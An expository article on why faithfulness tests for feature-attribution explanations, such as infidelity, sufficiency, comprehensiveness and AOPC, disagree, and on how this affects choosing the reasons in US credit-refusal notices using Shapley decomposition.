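Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the scores (12, 3, 2, 1) have no error on infidelity. But keeping only x1 and x2 gives an output of 1, which is 19 below the full output, so the same scores do worst on sufficiency. They also do worst on comprehensiveness, where removing x1 and x2 lowers the output by only 14, while removing x3 and x4 lowers it by 19. A different list does best on each test, and any two tests rank some pair of lists in opposite orders.

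The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output. The tests conflict because its features interact. For example, x1 and x2 together give 1, and adding x3 raises the output to 19. If the effects of removal added up, removing a set R would lower the output by the effects of the features in R, and keeping only R would lower it by the effects of all the others. These two drops would always sum to the same total, so the set with the highest comprehensiveness would also have the lowest sufficiency. Scores with zero infidelity would rank those features first, so all three tests would agree on the best explanation. They could still disagree about two flawed explanations, because infidelity depends on the sizes of the scores, while the other two tests depend only on which features come first.

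### How often tests conflict in practice

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they ask what it measures. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network, using a network that classified small colour photographs with 86% accuracy. They checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order on all 10,000 test images. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the order is always the same and about 0 if it is random, and researchers often treat a test with a value below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any test was 0.48, for AOPC with removed pixels set to the average colour, and AOPC with random colours had a value of 0.22.

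A low alpha doesn't prove that the test is flawed, because the most accurate method may differ between images. For example, occlusion finds the best removal order when the features' effects are additive, but not when one feature can replace another, as in the three-feature example.

Tomsett and colleagues also removed the lowest-scored pixels first, in which case a small fall in the network's output is good. This reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. The reversal was probably partly because the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing pixels that counted against the predicted class could hardly raise its output. SHAP and gradient times input, which give negative scores to such pixels, did worse than random on this test overall but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower.

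Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one network and one dataset, and that their results illustrate what can go wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses their checks, notes that consistency is only a minimum requirement. A test that always ranked the edge detector first would be perfectly consistent, even though the edge detector ignores the model.

A much larger benchmark found the same problem. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran 17 attribution methods through 20 tests on images, 3D volumes and point clouds, for 7,560 combinations in all. For each method, they asked whether the ranks it received from the different faithfulness tests varied significantly less than random ranks would. The table gives the share of the nine combinations of image dataset and network in which they did:

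| Method | Share of combinations with better-than-random agreement |
|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 100% |
| SHAP (the version that samples sets of features) | 78% |
| Gradient | 67% |
| LIME | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 33% |
| Gradient times input | 22% |
| Occlusion | 0% |

Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. A high share means only that the tests agree about a method's rank, which could be a bad one, and a low share doesn't prove that the ranks are random, since about ten tests give little statistical power. But the typical disagreement was large. On one standard network, the ranks that the tests gave to a method had an average standard deviation of 3.35 places, compared with about 4 for completely random ranks among 14 methods.

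Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on many tests and averaging the ranks. This protects against a single odd test, but the average has no clear meaning if the tests measure different things. In the four-feature model, (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best average rank, 1.67, even though (12, 3, 2, 1) gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own.

The number of tests makes the choice harder. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduced or used ways to evaluate explanations, sorted their tests into 41 groups, and found no agreed standard. Even tests in the same group can conflict. DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, groups sensitivity-n, infidelity and completeness together in its online catalogue because all three compare scores with the model's response to altered inputs. But in the three-feature example,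 occlusion gets the best possible correlation on sensitivity-n when one feature is removed and the worst when two are removed.

### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues break each test down into its altered inputs, the response that counts as favourable, and the way of combining results. Four of the tests look like this:

| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
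|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | A fall close to the one the scores predict | Average of squared errors |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | A large fall | None, since there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | A small fall | None, since there is one comparison |
| AOPC | Top 1, 2, …, L features removed | A large fall | Average |

As the table shows, AOPC and comprehensiveness both give an explanation a higher score when the output falls, but they use different inputs. The prediction gap on important features also alters the top-ranked features, but it gives a higher score for any large change in the output, up or down. A top-ranked feature that counts strongly against the prediction would therefore raise an explanation's score on the prediction gap and lower it on AOPC.

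The framework covers only tests that choose altered inputs without using the model and then measure only the model's outputs. It excludes ROAR because ROAR trains a new model. It also seems to exclude Robustness-S, because that test uses the model to search for the smallest change that flips the class.

### Faulty, different or incomplete?

There is good evidence that some disagreements between tests come from flaws in measurement, which researchers could fix. The colour of the removed pixels shouldn't affect which explanation is accurate, yet it changed the rankings in experiments by Tomsett and colleagues, and unfamiliar inputs can distort a removal test. But better measurement can't resolve every disagreement, because the tests don't all measure the same quantity. They conflict even in the four-feature model, where there is no sampling noise and the outputs are known exactly. Removing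 x1 and x2 lowers the output by 14, and keeping only those two lowers it by 19.

Researchers may also hold rival ideas of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. Someone who agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that an explanation must match the model's reasoning process could reject every test in the table, since two networks with different internal steps can have identical outputs. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the tests they studied share a standard of accuracy, because they all check a claim against the model's outputs and differ only in the claim. This is true of those tests, but the framework includes only tests of this kind, so it can't show that the wider field shares the standard.

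Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general notion of faithfulness is incomplete. A list of scores can be checked for accuracy only after someone specifies what the scores mean. The scores (12, 3, 2, 1) could mean that removing x1 alone lowers the output by 12, which is true, or that x1 and x2 are enough to support the output, which is false. Only the intended use can determine which claim to test. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar conclusion about the methods that produce the scores and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind them.

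The main danger of this view is that it could be used to justify any choice of test. A lender in a legal dispute could pick whichever test favours its explanation and say that its purpose required that test. The remedy is to justify the choice by the explanation's intended use, preferably before seeing the results. The view also allows that, once a user has settled on a claim, two ways of estimating the same quantity can still disagree because one of them is poor.

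The argument from incompleteness seems right for conflicts among removal tests. Whether it helps in practice depends on how far a real use of the scores can determine which test should decide.

### Stating the reasons for a refusal of credit

US credit law provides a good test case. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and doesn't allow the lender to leave out a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

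The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system, but does not require either one. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The CFPB also accepts other methods with "substantially similar" results.

Even these two examples can conflict. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of credit history and 20 for utilisation, the share of available credit in use. If applicants who just passed average 15 and 30, this applicant falls further short on utilisation. If all applicants average 30 and 35, the applicant falls further short on credit history. The score here is just the sum of the points, so the conflict comes entirely from the choice of reference.

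According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notices are meant to discourage lenders from discriminating, by making them explain their decisions, and to let applicants see where they fell short and correct any errors. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from the same regulation and declared that the underlying law does not recognise liability for policies with a discriminatory effect. The regulation still requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions.

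#### The bank's procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a complex model makes the prediction. The method of Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, works as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference's log-odds of default from the applicant's. If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)).
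3. Group closely related features, such as several measures of missed payments, into one factor.
4. Divide the difference among the factors with Baseline Shapley, and report the factors with the largest contributions.

They illustrated it with a neural network trained on simulated data for 50,000 customers. The network refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile. The age of the applicant's oldest credit account contributed 59% of the difference and recent credit inquiries 36%, so the notice would name those two.

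Grouping related features can also change which reasons a notice gives. For another applicant, the two largest contributions before grouping were the number of accounts with missed payments (31%) and the amount past due (29%). A two-reason notice would have described one problem twice. After grouping, missed payments contributed 76% and credit age 30%, with small negative contributions from other factors, so the notice would name both. But a group can be too broad to help an applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

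#### The choice of reference

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the CFPB's examples uses applicants who just passed, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know what separates them from approval. But the other example uses all applicants, so the regulation permits a reference near the threshold but doesn't require one.

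Nair and colleagues report log-odds of −0.88 for the refused applicant, −1.10 for the approval threshold and −4.12 for the reference. The applicant is 0.22 from approval, which is only 7% of the 3.24 difference between the applicant and the reference. The other 93% is the difference between someone who would just pass and someone with excellent credit, and the factors behind it may not be the ones that would get this applicant approved.

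Nair and colleagues allow other references, including the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant. They worry that the boundary is only an estimate, and that it may be hard to explain why each applicant has a different reference. Using the average of applicants who just passed would give everyone the same reference, but in a model with interactions that average profile might not pass. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* instead compares the applicant with several real profiles that passed and averages the contributions. It also warns that contributions can add up exactly even when the reference is inappropriate.

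#### The treatment of joint effects

The setting doesn't determine how to share an effect that two factors have only together. To examine this choice, Shanklin and colleagues turn the bank's procedure into a test. They replace random groups of factors D with the reference values and compute

correlation between s(x) − s(x∖D) and the share of the notice's factors that are in D

where s is the log-odds of default. With suitable weights on the groups, they prove that this correlation ranks notices of equal length exactly as the average Baseline Shapley contribution of their factors does. The procedure's own notices therefore always win, so passing the test is no evidence in their favour. Its use is to expose what the procedure rewards.

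In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Baseline Shapley gives credit history and utilisation 2 each. With room for two reasons, the best notice depends on what the lender adds up:

| Factors named | Sum of Shapley contributions | Fall when both change together | Sum of falls when each changes alone |
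|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments, credit history | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The bank's procedure would name missed payments and inquiries, so an applicant whose utilisation figure was wrong would have no reason to check it. Yet correcting that figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, as would changing the credit history, and no other single change would lower them as much. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each alone is no better as a general rule. If either of two bad factors were enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one would not remove it, so this method would attribute none of the penalty to either factor, as with x1 and x2 in the three-feature example.

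Shapley contributions are a reasonable choice if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. If the purpose is to help applicants find errors, the effect of correcting each factor on its own is a better basis. The regulation does not specify which should take priority, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. In this example the lender could name all four factors, but with ten or twenty it would have to choose.

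State law may serve part of the notice's purpose. From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them and to let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Applicants could then find the wrong utilisation figure themselves, but they could not tell from a full list of data which errors mattered most.

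### Matching the test to the use

Other uses leave less room for argument:

| Use | What the scores need to get right | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of a slight change to one feature | Sign and size of the slope | Infidelity with small changes to one feature at a time |
| Predicting the effect of a particular larger change | Size of that effect | Run the model with the change |
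| Dividing an amount, such as an insurance premium, among features | Shares of the total | Completeness, with a stated baseline and sharing rule |
| Finding the words a prediction depends on | Order of removal | AOPC, compared with the best ranking found by search |
| Finding a short passage that supports an answer on its own | Which features are enough | Sufficiency or insertion |
| Looking for artefacts | High scores only for features the model uses | A planted signal, in one model that uses it and one that ignores it |
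| Finding features to hold constant across a population | Share of the output's variance | Total Sobol index |
| Choosing reasons for a refusal | What separates the applicant from approval | Replace factors, alone and together, with values from applicants who just passed |

After choosing a test, a user should still check how reliable it is for their model. For AOPC on images, they can repeat the test with several fill colours and check how often the overall winner also wins on individual images. If the winner changes with the colour, the user should choose the colour that best represents the change they care about, or treat the methods as tied.
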